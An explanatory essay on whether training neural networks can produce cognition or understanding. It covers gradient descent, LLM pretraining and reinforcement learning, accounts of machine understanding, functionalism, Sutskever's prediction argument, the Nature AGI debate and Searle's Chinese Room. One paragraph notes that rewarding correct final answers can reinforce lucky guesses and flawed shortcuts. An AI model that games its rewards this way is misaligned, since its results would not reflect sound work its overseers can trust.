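# Can cognition emerge from training neural networks on data?

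## What the question asks and what training a network involves

An artificial neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples. Engineers set the program's general form, and a training procedure adjusts the many numbers in it, sometimes billions, until the output fits the data. Any program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted in this way, rather than from rules written by hand, is called a statistical learner. The best-known networks today are large language models (LLMs), which underlie ChatGPT and similar systems and produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

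The disputed claim is that a large enough statistical learner, trained on enough data, can come to understand what the data are about. Supporters argue that fitting rich data well eventually requires some internal grasp of whatever produced the data, and that training can develop it. Critics argue that a statistical learner can only reproduce patterns, however skilfully, and that fluent language and the word "neural" make the process look like more than it is.

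In this debate, cognition means acquiring and using information, in activities such as perceiving, reasoning and planning. Understanding is narrower and means grasping how the parts of something depend on one another. A person who understands a bicycle, for example, can work out what happens when the chain comes off. In the loose sense, an ability "emerges" from training if nobody built it in, though philosophers and physicists also use the word in stricter senses.

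Researchers are divided on the claim. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked 327 active researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds and studies language software, about a closely related claim, that some model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense if given enough data and computing power. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. The share rose to 67% for a model with access to images, sensor readings and similar data. The survey predates ChatGPT and reached about 5% of the people eligible for it, so it gives only a rough picture of opinion in mid-2022. It also deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked respondents to use the word as they thought the field should, so some of the disagreement may be about what the word means rather than what models can do.

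A later survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), asked 303 researchers from several fields about intelligence between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 29% considered the LLM systems of the time intelligent. Most respondents agreed that intelligence involves generalisation (86%), adaptability (83%) and reasoning (83%), and for each of these qualities, more than half thought the systems lacked it. The few who named building intelligent systems as their research goal were more likely to consider existing systems intelligent.

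*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) divides the debate into three camps. "Anthropomorphisers" freely apply words like "understanding" to LLMs, "deflationists" insist on statistical or mathematical descriptions, and "indifferentists" care only whether the outputs are good, so they see no point in the question. (The label "anthropomorphiser" is a little unfair, since it ordinarily implies a mistake.) Against the indifferentists, the paper describes a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling case and must decide whether to trust its diagnosis. A score of 95% on a medical benchmark, a standard set of test questions, is not enough to go on, because a model can earn it through superficial cues. The model's record on similar cases would be more helpful, but the doctor can't tell which cases are similar without knowing the causes of the disease, which she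 is trying to find out. She therefore has to ask whether the process that produced the answer tracks how causes, symptoms and treatments are related, or only how medical writers tend to phrase things.

Queloz and Beckmann conclude that anyone who draws this distinction has reintroduced the concept of understanding, whatever word they use for it. A deflationist could accept the distinction and still refuse to use the word "understanding". But the argument does show that a complete list of the model's arithmetic operations would leave a practical question unanswered.

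### How training changes a network

A neural network, named for its loose resemblance to nerve cells, consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. One common function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With this function, a unit with inputs 2 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −3 computes 1 − 3 = −2 and outputs 0. Without a non-linear function, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, which a single layer could compute.

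At the start of training, the weights are usually random and the output is useless. Training requires a number that measures how bad the output is, called the loss or error, and a method for changing the weights to reduce it. The standard method is gradient descent.

The smallest possible network has one weight *w* and one input *x*, and it predicts *w* × *x*. Suppose *w* starts at 1 and the only training example pairs the input 2 with the target 6. The network predicts 1 × 2 = 2. The squared error, which is the square of the gap between prediction and target, is (2 − 6)² = 16.

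The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes. For squared error it equals 2 × (*wx* − target) × *x*, which here is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that a larger weight would give a smaller error. Gradient descent moves the weight in the direction that lowers the error, by the gradient times a small number, the step size. With a step size of 0.1:

new *w* = 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6

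The prediction is now 5.2 and the error is (5.2 − 6)² = 0.64. A second step brings the weight to 2.92 and the error to about 0.026, and further steps bring the weight closer to 3, where the error is zero. The step size matters because a value of 0.3 would have moved the weight past 3 to 5.8 on the first step and raised the error to 31.36.

This small network ends up multiplying by three, but other rules also fit the example. Adding four to the input turns 2 into 6, as does squaring it and adding two, or using a table with a single entry. The network learned multiplication because its form allowed no other rule. Large networks have far more freedom, and very different settings of their weights can give the same error on the training examples but may behave quite differently on a new input.

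Large networks learn in much the same way as small ones, but with more weights to keep track of. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the output through the layers and finds the gradient for every weight in one pass, after which all the weights change slightly at once. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how repeating this over millions or billions of examples gradually tunes the network into a configuration that does the task well. Nobody has to enter a fact or a rule about the subject matter. Both sides of the debate can accept this account of training, but they disagree about whether the finished weights amount to cognition.

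### Predicting text, and the training that follows

A language model's training examples are stretches of text, cut into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments or punctuation marks. In an example from *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), one common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each with an identifying number. Tokens need not have meaning on their own. The network turns each identifier into a list of numbers, which training can adjust, and passes these lists through its layers.

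Nearly all current LLMs use a design called the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention adjusts the list of numbers for one token based on other tokens in the text. The list for "bat" may at first represent features of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment. If "baseball" appears earlier in the text, the layers can remove the animal features. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Given "To be or not to", a trained model might assign the highest probability to "be".

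The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually followed. If that probability was 0.1, the loss is about 2.3, and if it was 0.5, the loss is about 0.7. Gradient descent then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, as in the single-weight example. The next token in the text serves as the target, so developers can train on trillions of words from websites, books and articles without anyone labeling them. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

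This first stage, pretraining, produces a base model. It continues text plausibly but, as Millière and Buckner point out, does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further.

One method trains the model on instruction data, which consists of example requests with good responses that people have written or selected. This makes the model more likely to answer a request. Another method uses human ratings. People compare several responses to the same request, and training makes the kind they prefer more probable. Usually a second network first learns to predict the ratings, because people could not judge every response the training needs. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reinforcement learning is the general name for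 training on rewards instead of correct examples.

Reinforcement learning can also work without human judges when a program can check the result. The model makes many attempts at a mathematical problem or a piece of software, each with a long stretch of intermediate working. A checker compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the software against tests, and the attempts that pass are rewarded. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempts. Keller and Eisenmann describe "reasoning" models, which produce such working before they respond, and report that it improves performance on tasks involving logic and relations. They also mention AlphaProof, a system trained by reinforcement learning on formal mathematics, which reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Formal proofs suit this training well because a program can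 verify every line.

The common description of LLMs as "trained only to predict text" is out of date. When a model trains on checked answers, it is rewarded when the whole attempt succeeds, not for resembling what a person would have written next. Much of the text it trains on is its own, though it still outputs one token at a time. Lin (2026) adds in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that instruction data and human ratings change the same weights that pretraining set, rather than putting a removable filter over an untouched text predictor.

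A reward for correct final answers strengthens lucky guesses and flawed shortcuts that produce them, as well as sound methods. The later stages of training therefore supply no argument for machine understanding, though they remove one bad argument against it. Millière and Buckner call that bad argument the "redescription fallacy": the inference from "the model's pretraining minimised prediction error" to "all the model does is predict tokens, so it cannot reason". This inference leaves out the later training. It would fail even for a base model, because the measure used to train a system does not fully describe what the system does. Millière and Buckner conclude that facts about the design and the training data can settle some questions in advance, but that for many abilities one has to examine the trained model.

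### What it means to ask whether a system understands

It helps to know what would count as a finding before examining a model. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) recast the issue as the question "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is the target of understanding. Their aim is to make people say which account of understanding they are using, not to defend a particular one.

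T and S both need to be specified carefully. T might be English syntax, the meanings of words, or the person the system is talking to, and a system could do well on one and badly on another. S might be a whole class of systems (transformer-based LLMs), one trained model with fixed weights, that model with tools such as a search engine, or a larger system that includes people.

These arrangements perform very differently in practice. Lin cites GeneGPT, which gave a language model access to public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. He also cites a trial in which physicians with access to the model GPT-4 did only 2 percentage points better at diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, a difference that could be chance. GPT-4 alone did 16 points better than the conventional group. In a later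 trial that redesigned how clinicians' judgements were combined with the model's, clinicians reached 82–85% accuracy, against 75% with conventional resources. A claim that "the AI" does or does not understand diagnosis could refer to any of these arrangements.

The word "understand" raises a deeper problem, which Chen and colleagues illustrate with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of observed times and distances. EQUATION computes the distance from Newtonian physics, *d* = ½*gt*², where *t* is the time and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. On a certain test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%. LOOK-UP can score higher because its table records how far real objects fell, whereas EQUATION's formula ignores air resistance.

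Two scientists look at these results. Dr Benchmark thinks performance is at least part of what understanding is, and so ranks LOOK-UP higher. Dr Decode thinks performance is only indirect evidence of understanding, and ranks EQUATION higher because its internal structure captures something of the process that generated the data. They agree on every score and on how each program works. Running the same test again could not settle their disagreement, because they disagree about what the scores are evidence of.

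The example is close to real training, because gradient descent could produce either program. If a learner has one adjustable number for each time on the list, the error falls as each number approaches the distance measured for that time, and the result is LOOK-UP. If it has a single adjustable number to multiply by *t*², the result is EQUATION, with a value of about 4.9 (half of *g*, in metres and seconds) if air resistance is slight. Here the designer's choice of form determines which program results. A large network can represent both kinds of solution and mixtures of them, and a low training error does not show which kind it has.

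Dr Decode's position is what Chen and colleagues call a model-based account, on which understanding depends on a system's internal properties, such as its representations or algorithms. EQUATION explicitly encodes how distance depends on time, while LOOK-UP does not, even over the range where both give the same answers. It is hard to specify which internal properties matter and how to detect them. Another worry is that a system could have the right internal structure but not use it. We would hesitate to say that a person understood the law of gravitation if she constantly misapplied it, even if a brain scan showed the law encoded in her head.

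Ability-based accounts define understanding by what a system can do. Someone who holds such an account need not agree with Dr Benchmark, because abilities extend beyond the questions on one test. If both programs are asked about 2.5 seconds when the table has entries only for whole seconds, LOOK-UP has nothing to return, while EQUATION gives about 30.6 metres. An ability-based account that counts generalisation can therefore also favour EQUATION. The difficulty for these accounts is inferring what a system can do from what it has done. EQUATION's success with objects in a vacuum, for example, doesn't show whether it understands falling objects in general or only compact ones falling where there is no air. No finite record of answers can settle this, and one reason to look inside a system is that its workings may help to do so.

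Either kind of account can add further requirements, including one about a system's history. Suppose an image classifier labels a picture "class 949". Its internal features and success rate do not by themselves settle that class 949 is about strawberries; the photographs used in training, and what the people who labelled them had in mind, seem to matter too. Chen and colleagues give the example of an AI therapist that has come to know a patient called Alex. Another Alex, whom the system has never met, is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. If the system understands only the Alex it has met, then history makes a difference that neither internal structure nor ability can explain. The history requirement gives no simple ranking in the case of falling objects. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, they tie it directly to real objects,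 but the understanding they support looks narrow, and it would be generous to call it an understanding of gravity.

The other requirement is experience. In an example that Chen and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Stephen Turner, a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The mother means that her daughter has not felt love, not that she misunderstands the word. On this view, understanding some things requires having felt something. The requirement is most plausible for understanding other people, such as someone who is grieving, and has little bearing on understanding the difference between a table and an equation. Even in understanding other people, experience might only be a way to acquire the right internal model rather than part of the understanding itself.

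This debate overlaps with the one about consciousness only on whether cognition requires experience. Consciousness is a matter of whether a system has experiences at all, whereas cognition concerns how it acquires and uses information. Lin keeps the two apart by crediting current LLMs with functional understanding in limited domains, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, while denying that they have phenomenal consciousness or the embodied understanding of a human being. Philosophers disagree about whether the two can be separated so cleanly. Chen and colleagues mention the difference between being told that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and seeing a bowling ball beside a peppercorn. Some think the deeper grasp that comes with the picture depends on conscious imagination. If so, a system without experience could not have at least one kind of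 understanding.

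## The view that training can produce cognition

Psychologists defended a version of this view long before any neural network could hold a conversation. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), James McClelland, David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton asked why people were so much better than computers at seeing, talking and planning, even though computers were faster and more precise. They proposed that the brain is better designed for these tasks. A conventional program runs one step at a time, while the brain has a vast number of simple units that work at the same time, exciting or inhibiting each other.

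One of their examples is the sentence "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York." Readers know that canyons don't fly, so they take "flying to New York" to describe the speaker. In "I saw the sheep grazing in the field", the phrase in the same position describes the sheep. Readers have to work out the grammar and the meaning together because each depends on the other, which is awkward for a program that must finish one before starting the other. In a network, units that stand for possible readings can strengthen or weaken one another until the network settles on a consistent combination.

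McClelland and colleagues treated the rules and concepts of traditional psychology as approximate descriptions of what many such units do together. They also admitted that their models were at an early stage and captured only simplified versions of real tasks. They had arguments for this kind of network, but still had little evidence of how much it could learn from training.

Hinton thinks LLMs have since provided the evidence. In a 2025 lecture described in *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* (Kalvapalle, 2025), he argued that they understand language and do not merely regurgitate it. He traces them to a small language model he introduced in 1985 as a theory of how people learn what words mean. R&D World quotes him as saying that "we understand language in much the same way as these large language models". Part of his reason is that researchers who tried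 to explain language with symbolic rules never got their systems to work. Their failure counts in favour of networks, but networks could succeed at language without processing it the way people do.

### Functionalism and meaning from roles

Many supporters rely on functionalism, the philosophical view that a state is mental because of what it does, whatever it is made of. For example, the belief that it is raining typically comes from seeing or hearing rain, and it leads a person who wants to stay dry to pick up an umbrella. A functionalist would count a state inside a computer as the same belief if it had the same causes and effects and interacted with other states in the same way, even though the computer has no nerve cells.

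Scientists who study animals already assume that cognition can emerge from many systems with different structures, provided they are arranged in the right way. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) calls this the "cognition thesis". Researchers have looked for cognition in bees and octopuses, whose nervous systems differ greatly from ours, and more recently in bacteria, plants and slime moulds, which have no neurons.

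It may still seem mysterious how a list of numbers in a network could mean anything. In *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (2024), Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues explain the idea with fractions. Most computer processors have no built-in fractions, so a programmer can store one half as the pair (1, 2) and one third as (1, 3), and then define addition like this:

(*a*, *b*) + (*c*, *d*) = (*ad* + *cb*, *bd*)

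Adding the pairs (1, 2) and (1, 3) as fractions gives (5, 6), or five sixths. If the programmer instead defined addition entry by entry, the result would be (2, 5), which is wrong for fractions but right for steps on a map, where the pairs might mean "one east, two north" and "one east, three north". The pair (1, 2) represents a fraction only because of how the rest of the program uses it.

Philosophers call this account of meaning conceptual role semantics. Piantadosi and colleagues think many human concepts work this way, and that we know what a postage stamp is largely through its relations to letters, delivery and payment. They propose that a concept is a vector, an ordered list of numbers like those a language model uses for its tokens, and that its meaning comes from its relations to other vectors and from the computations that use it. The vector for "robin" can be closer to the vector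 for "bird" than the vector for "penguin" is, which fits people's sense that robins are more typical birds. Subtracting the vector for "car" from the vector for "cars" and adding the vector for "apple" gives a vector close to the one for "apples".

The arithmetic is less tidy than this example suggests, and Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge published criticisms of it. They don't claim that any existing model has human concepts right. Their stronger evidence concerns an old objection, that networks cannot build structured thoughts out of parts, as people do when they combine "friendly" and "crab". Researchers have encoded logic, tree-shaped structures and even complete programming languages in vectors, using systems called vector symbolic architectures. Vectors, which are lists of numbers, can therefore represent this kind of structure. But the researchers worked out those encodings by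 hand, so the result doesn't show what gradient descent will find.

Functionalism has a similar gap. It removes one reason to say that a computer could never think, but it doesn't establish that a particular network has states with the right roles. Functionalists also disagree about how closely the roles must match. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar argues that an input-output architecture comparable to a human brain's is enough for a conscious, intelligent mind, regardless of internal structure. A stricter functionalist would also require the inner states to interact as a mind's do.

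Critics sometimes miss that stricter version of functionalism. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026), Salvaggio describes functionalism as the assumption that a machine that consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. That is closer to behaviourism, which looks only at outward behaviour. A table of ready-made replies could behave as if it were intelligent and still have no state that plays the role of a belief, because no entry affects any other.

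### The argument from prediction

If functionalism leaves open what training produces, the training objective might help to settle it. In a March 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to ...". He argued that people's writing comes from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a system that must predict their words ever more accurately has to work out something about those thoughts. He accepted that this is statistics, but argued that compressing the statistics requires understanding what in the world creates them.

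There is some mathematics behind the idea. Suppose that *p* stands for the true probabilities of what comes next in the data and *q* for the model's probabilities. The cross-entropy loss on one token is −log *q*, which is the same as −log *p* + log(*p*/*q*). Averaging both sides over the data gives:

expected loss = entropy of the data + divergence between data and model

The entropy is the average of −log *p*. It measures how unpredictable the data are even to someone who knows the true probabilities, and training cannot lower it. The divergence is the average of log(*p*/*q*). It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities match the true ones.

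For a fair coin, the true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and the entropy is about 0.69. A model that gives heads 0.9 and tails 0.1 has an expected loss of about 1.20, so its divergence is 0.51. Training can remove the 0.51 by moving the model's probabilities to 0.5 each, but it can't remove the remaining 0.69, which is the coin's entropy. Any fall in expected loss therefore means that the model matches the source more closely, at least in the probabilities of the source's outputs.

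Sutskever's conclusion needs a further step, from matching what a source produces to capturing how it works. For example, there are 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a learner could memorise the sum of each. It could also learn to add in columns, which requires only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. To add 47 and 38, it adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8. For numbers up to 999, memorising requires a million sums, while the column method stays the same. As the data become more varied, memorising requires more storage, so a learner that has captured the procedure has a growing advantage.

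However, the formula doesn't guarantee that the network will learn the column method rather than a table of answers. Each sum has one right answer, so the entropy is zero, and a complete table and the column method both reach a loss of zero. A network with billions of weights can easily store 10,000 entries.

Suppose a learner trains on only 9,000 of the sums. The table and the column method both have a loss of zero on those. The table has no entries for the other 1,000, and if it spreads its probability evenly over the 199 possible answers, its loss on each is about 5.3. The expected loss over all 10,000 sums is then about 0.53 for the table and zero for the column method. But gradient descent works with the loss on the training examples, which is zero for both. Whether it finds the column method depends on the network's design and the details of training, which are not in the formula.

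A learner could also settle on something between a table and a general method. One rule might find the last digit of 47 + 38, which is 5, and another might estimate that the answer is in the eighties. Together they give 85 without carrying.

Average loss can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose only one token in 10,000 depends on knowing which of two events caused the other. If a model learns this and its probability for the right token rises from 0.1 to 0.9, its average loss falls by only about 0.0002. A supporter can argue that a tiny improvement in loss may therefore reflect a large gain in understanding. But such a small change also means that a model can have a very good average loss without that knowledge, and that training puts only slight pressure on the model to acquire it.

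The argument is strongest for ordinary language, which is too varied to tabulate. Prediction at that scale requires compression, and a compact account of how the data were produced is a good way to compress them. So it is reasonable to look for such accounts inside trained networks, but the loss alone cannot show that they are there. Sutskever himself later told Patel, in November 2025, that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "a very fundamental thing".

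### Simple objectives and complex means

Keller and Eisenmann use a comparison with evolution to argue that an objective as simple as predicting the next token could lead to something as complex as cognition. Doubt about this is part of what makes the redescription fallacy tempting. Natural selection simply favours organisms that survive and reproduce, yet it has produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds, because these behaviours helped their ancestors leave descendants. Similarly, a network trained only to reduce its prediction error might develop intermediate objectives and ways of representing its input that no one specified. Keller and Eisenmann cite evidence that transformers do come to optimise such intermediate objectives.

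The comparison with evolution shows that a simple objective does not imply simple processing, but it is weaker evidence that training *will* produce cognition. Bacteria also survive and reproduce, and have done so for billions of years without developing a nervous system. Complex minds evolved only in some lineages, where their benefits outweighed their disadvantages. A table of sums is roughly like a bacterium in that it does well on the objective by simple means.

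The two processes also differ. Animals act on their surroundings and compete with others that are evolving too, so new problems keep arising. In pretraining, the text is already written, and the network's predictions do not change it. Later training on checked answers is somewhat closer to the animal's situation, since the model is rewarded for its own attempts. Human text already contains the results of much reasoning, which arguably makes up for the fixed data in pretraining. In that case the network would not need to rediscover reasoning, but critics would have more grounds for saying that it had only copied the results.

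### Judging by what systems do

Philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think these arguments start in the wrong place. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they deny that they are functionalists and begin with the everyday observation that ChatGPT understands the question when someone asks it for the capital of France. They then argue that mental abilities come as a network, so a system that understands and answers questions also has beliefs, and one that has beliefs has other attitudes too. They conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", a phrase that *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes from their book.

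Cappelen and Dever make much of their case by attacking bad arguments for the opposing view. One is the inference from "an LLM is autocomplete" to "an LLM is *just* autocomplete", which closely resembles the redescription fallacy. They point out that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but nobody infers that he is just a basketball player. A sceptic could add that text prediction explains everything the system does. Cappelen and Dever then ask whether "everything" includes understanding questions. If it does, the sceptic has granted that the system understands them, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed the very point in dispute.

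They also object to treating every odd mistake as proof that there is no mind. Young children make things up and give irrelevant answers, and no one doubts that they have minds. Aliens with perfect recall would be wrong to conclude that humans are mindless because we can't remember what happened 742 days ago. Keller and Eisenmann agree, arguing that if cognition is a matter of degree and varies even among people, failure at one task cannot show that a whole ability is absent.

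The opening observation is the weak point, because critics accept that ChatGPT replies "Paris" but deny that the reply shows understanding. Describing the exchange as understanding therefore seems to rely on the same sort of assumption that Cappelen and Dever find in the sceptic. They defend their starting point at length, arguing that we normally learn about minds by observation. In what they call "games of lacks", a critic argues that understanding requires some property, such as a body, that LLMs lack, and concludes that LLMs don't understand. One can also argue in reverse that LLMs do understand, so either they have the property or understanding doesn't require it. Both arguments are valid. Which one to accept depends on whether one is more confident that ChatGPT understands or that understanding requires a body, and the observation alone doesn't decide that.

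A February 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, draws on much more evidence. In it, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current LLMs already have artificial general intelligence (AGI). (Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher, is not the Chen who wrote *Machine understanding*.) They use inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence. They write that we judge other people to be intelligent without looking inside their heads: "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving" (quoted in Daily Nous, a philosophy news site). They ask for the same standard for machines.

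Chen, Belkin and colleagues define general intelligence as breadth across subjects such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real depth in each. They don't require perfection, since no human being has mastered everything. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest, the Turing-test level, includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. The group holds that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on weaker evidence.

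They also answer several objections. LLMs make things up, but people also have false memories and often assert them confidently. LLMs need far more data than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one. LLMs do not set their own goals, but an oracle that spoke only when asked could still be intelligent. LLMs have no bodies, but people would consider an alien that communicated only by radio intelligent, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

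Several philosophers who commented at Daily Nous found these answers too quick. Will Conner pointed out that the serious argument for embodiment is about learning from the effects of one's actions, which Hawking could do. (Models whose answers are checked during training do get feedback, though of a narrow kind.) Daniel Story noticed that the comment defines AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but then calls it anthropocentric to include tasks involving movement. Elisa Freschi thought the chess answer missed the point about data, since a child who learns from so little must be learning in a different way. The chess answer shows that slow learners can reach the same level, but Freschi's objection is about whether they have learned the same thing.

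The question of world models matters more for whether training produces understanding. Chen, Belkin and colleagues say that having a world model requires only being able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. By this definition, a system that gives the right answers has a world model, however it works inside. Dr Decode, who ranked EQUATION above LOOK-UP, would not accept this definition.

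#### Could something else explain the behaviour?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in another comment at Daily Nous, argued that behaviour alone could never be enough to establish intelligence. A large enough look-up table could hold a suitable reply to anything a person might type, and nobody would call it intelligent. He added that an inference to the best explanation has to use all the available evidence, including where the behaviour came from. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but would have reason to look more closely if many people were working hard to make imitation fruit. We know that engineers built LLMs and that LLMs did not grow up or go to school, so Maudlin thinks we should not interpret their behaviour as we would a person's.

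The table proves that good replies don't logically guarantee intelligence. But real models can't be such tables, because the table would be too large. Even if only ten tokens made sense at each point in a prompt of 100 tokens, there would be 10<sup>100</sup> possible prompts, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin accepts that such a table is impossible in practice but says this doesn't matter, because LLMs show that an unintelligent system with good outputs can be much smaller. This reply assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which the argument was supposed to establish. His point about how LLMs are made is harder to dismiss. Developers train models on human writing and reward replies that people like, so we would expect human-sounding replies whether or not the models understood anything.

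Salvaggio raises the same worry when he says it is circular to build and evaluate a system with the same tests. This weakens the evidence from conversation more than the evidence from problem solving, because whether a program runs doesn't depend on how human it looks. Salvaggio concedes that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

A related objection is that LLMs only interpolate, filling in gaps between examples they have seen, and so must fail on anything new. One contributor to a discussion at Leiter Reports, a philosophy blog, replied that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation breaks down when inputs have thousands of dimensions. Suppose an input has 1,000 independent features, and each has a 99% chance of falling within the range seen in training. The chance that all of them do is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or less than 1 in 20,000.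 By this measure, nearly every new input requires a network to extrapolate. Interpolation alone therefore does little to explain why networks succeed, though the calculation doesn't show that they extrapolate intelligently.

The most direct reply to the *Nature* comment came from Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus, who published a short response in the same journal and a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and then did the same with pictures they had never seen. They say this skill does not imply that the birds could reason flexibly about anything else.

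They also describe a study in which people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The models often reached the same verdicts as people but used different criteria. When sources were controversial and evidence was incomplete, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to answer confidently even when the input explicitly mentioned the uncertainty. Counting matching verdicts would not have revealed these differences. The finding gives the rival explanation some support because it shows that the two processes differ in a way that would matter to anyone relying on the answer.

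This difference doesn't show that the models' process isn't cognition. The researchers found it by examining more behaviour, which is roughly what Chen, Belkin and colleagues recommend when they say that no single test is definitive. The *Nature* comment also already accepts that intelligence need not follow the human pattern. It would count against the models if their process failed where understanding would hold up. Quattrociocchi and colleagues claim that it does, citing medical studies in which models that scored well on tests became unstable after minor changes to the questions. They also cite small economic returns from AI, but that is weaker evidence, since returns also depend on how firms use a system.

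Chen, Belkin and colleagues do not appear to have published an answer to the reply. Their original comment anticipates the economic point by treating profitability as a possible result of intelligence, not part of its definition. It offers less on the point about unlike processes. They ask that we judge machines as we judge people, but they do not explain how the models reach their answers. Leon Bergen, a co-author, told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the abilities emerged.

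Both sides were arguing about general intelligence, which is much more than cognition. The pigeons in the 1964 experiment lacked general intelligence, but they perceived the photographs, learned from them and applied what they had learned to new ones.

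## The view that learning from text gives form without meaning

The pigeons learned from photographs, but a language model is pretrained only on text. Many critics think this leaves out what the text is about. Some argue that no computer program could supply what is missing, however the program was made. Others make this claim only about programs that learn from text alone.

### The Chinese Room

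The best-known argument that running a program is never enough for understanding comes from the philosopher John Searle. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to software from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People who hear this say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never says so. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters concluded that the program literally understood the story.

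Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and he follows the rules to choose which symbols to pass back, recognizing them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are questions about a story. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the same rules as a program doesn't understand Chinese either, because it does only what he does.

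The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* lays out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle's explanation is that programs have syntax (rules that respond to the shapes of symbols) but no semantics (the meanings of those symbols). In *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, Searle (1990) distinguishes whether a machine can think from whether it could do so just by running a program. In his view, the brain is a machine that thinks because of its biology, and he leaves open whether some other material could do the same.

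The most common objection is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the stacks of symbols, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle replies that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. Everything in the system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbol means "hamburger".

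The computer scientist John McCarthy didn't think memorising the rules changed anything. His *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) compares the man to Mr Hyde and the process he carries out in his head to Dr Jekyll. The man doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy argues that the process does, provided it meets certain other conditions. An example from the philosopher David Cole makes this less strange. If someone outside asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't describe Searle, and his memories and opinions won't influence them. So if anyone understands the questions, it isn't Searle, and his ignorance of Chinese can't show that nobody does.

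Searle thinks the systems reply assumes that there is a second mind. He says the supposed Chinese speaker knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He adds that his stomach can also be described as processing information, and nobody thinks it understands anything. A functionalist could answer that nothing in a stomach plays the role of a belief, but she would then have to show that something in the room does. The systems reply exposes a gap in Searle's argument but gives no reason to think that the system understands.

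Another objection is that a computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs could learn about hamburgers as a child does. Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot in place of the computer. The camera's signals reach him as more meaningless symbols, and some of the symbols he passes out happen to move the robot's legs. He also points out that anyone who says the robot is needed has conceded that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding.

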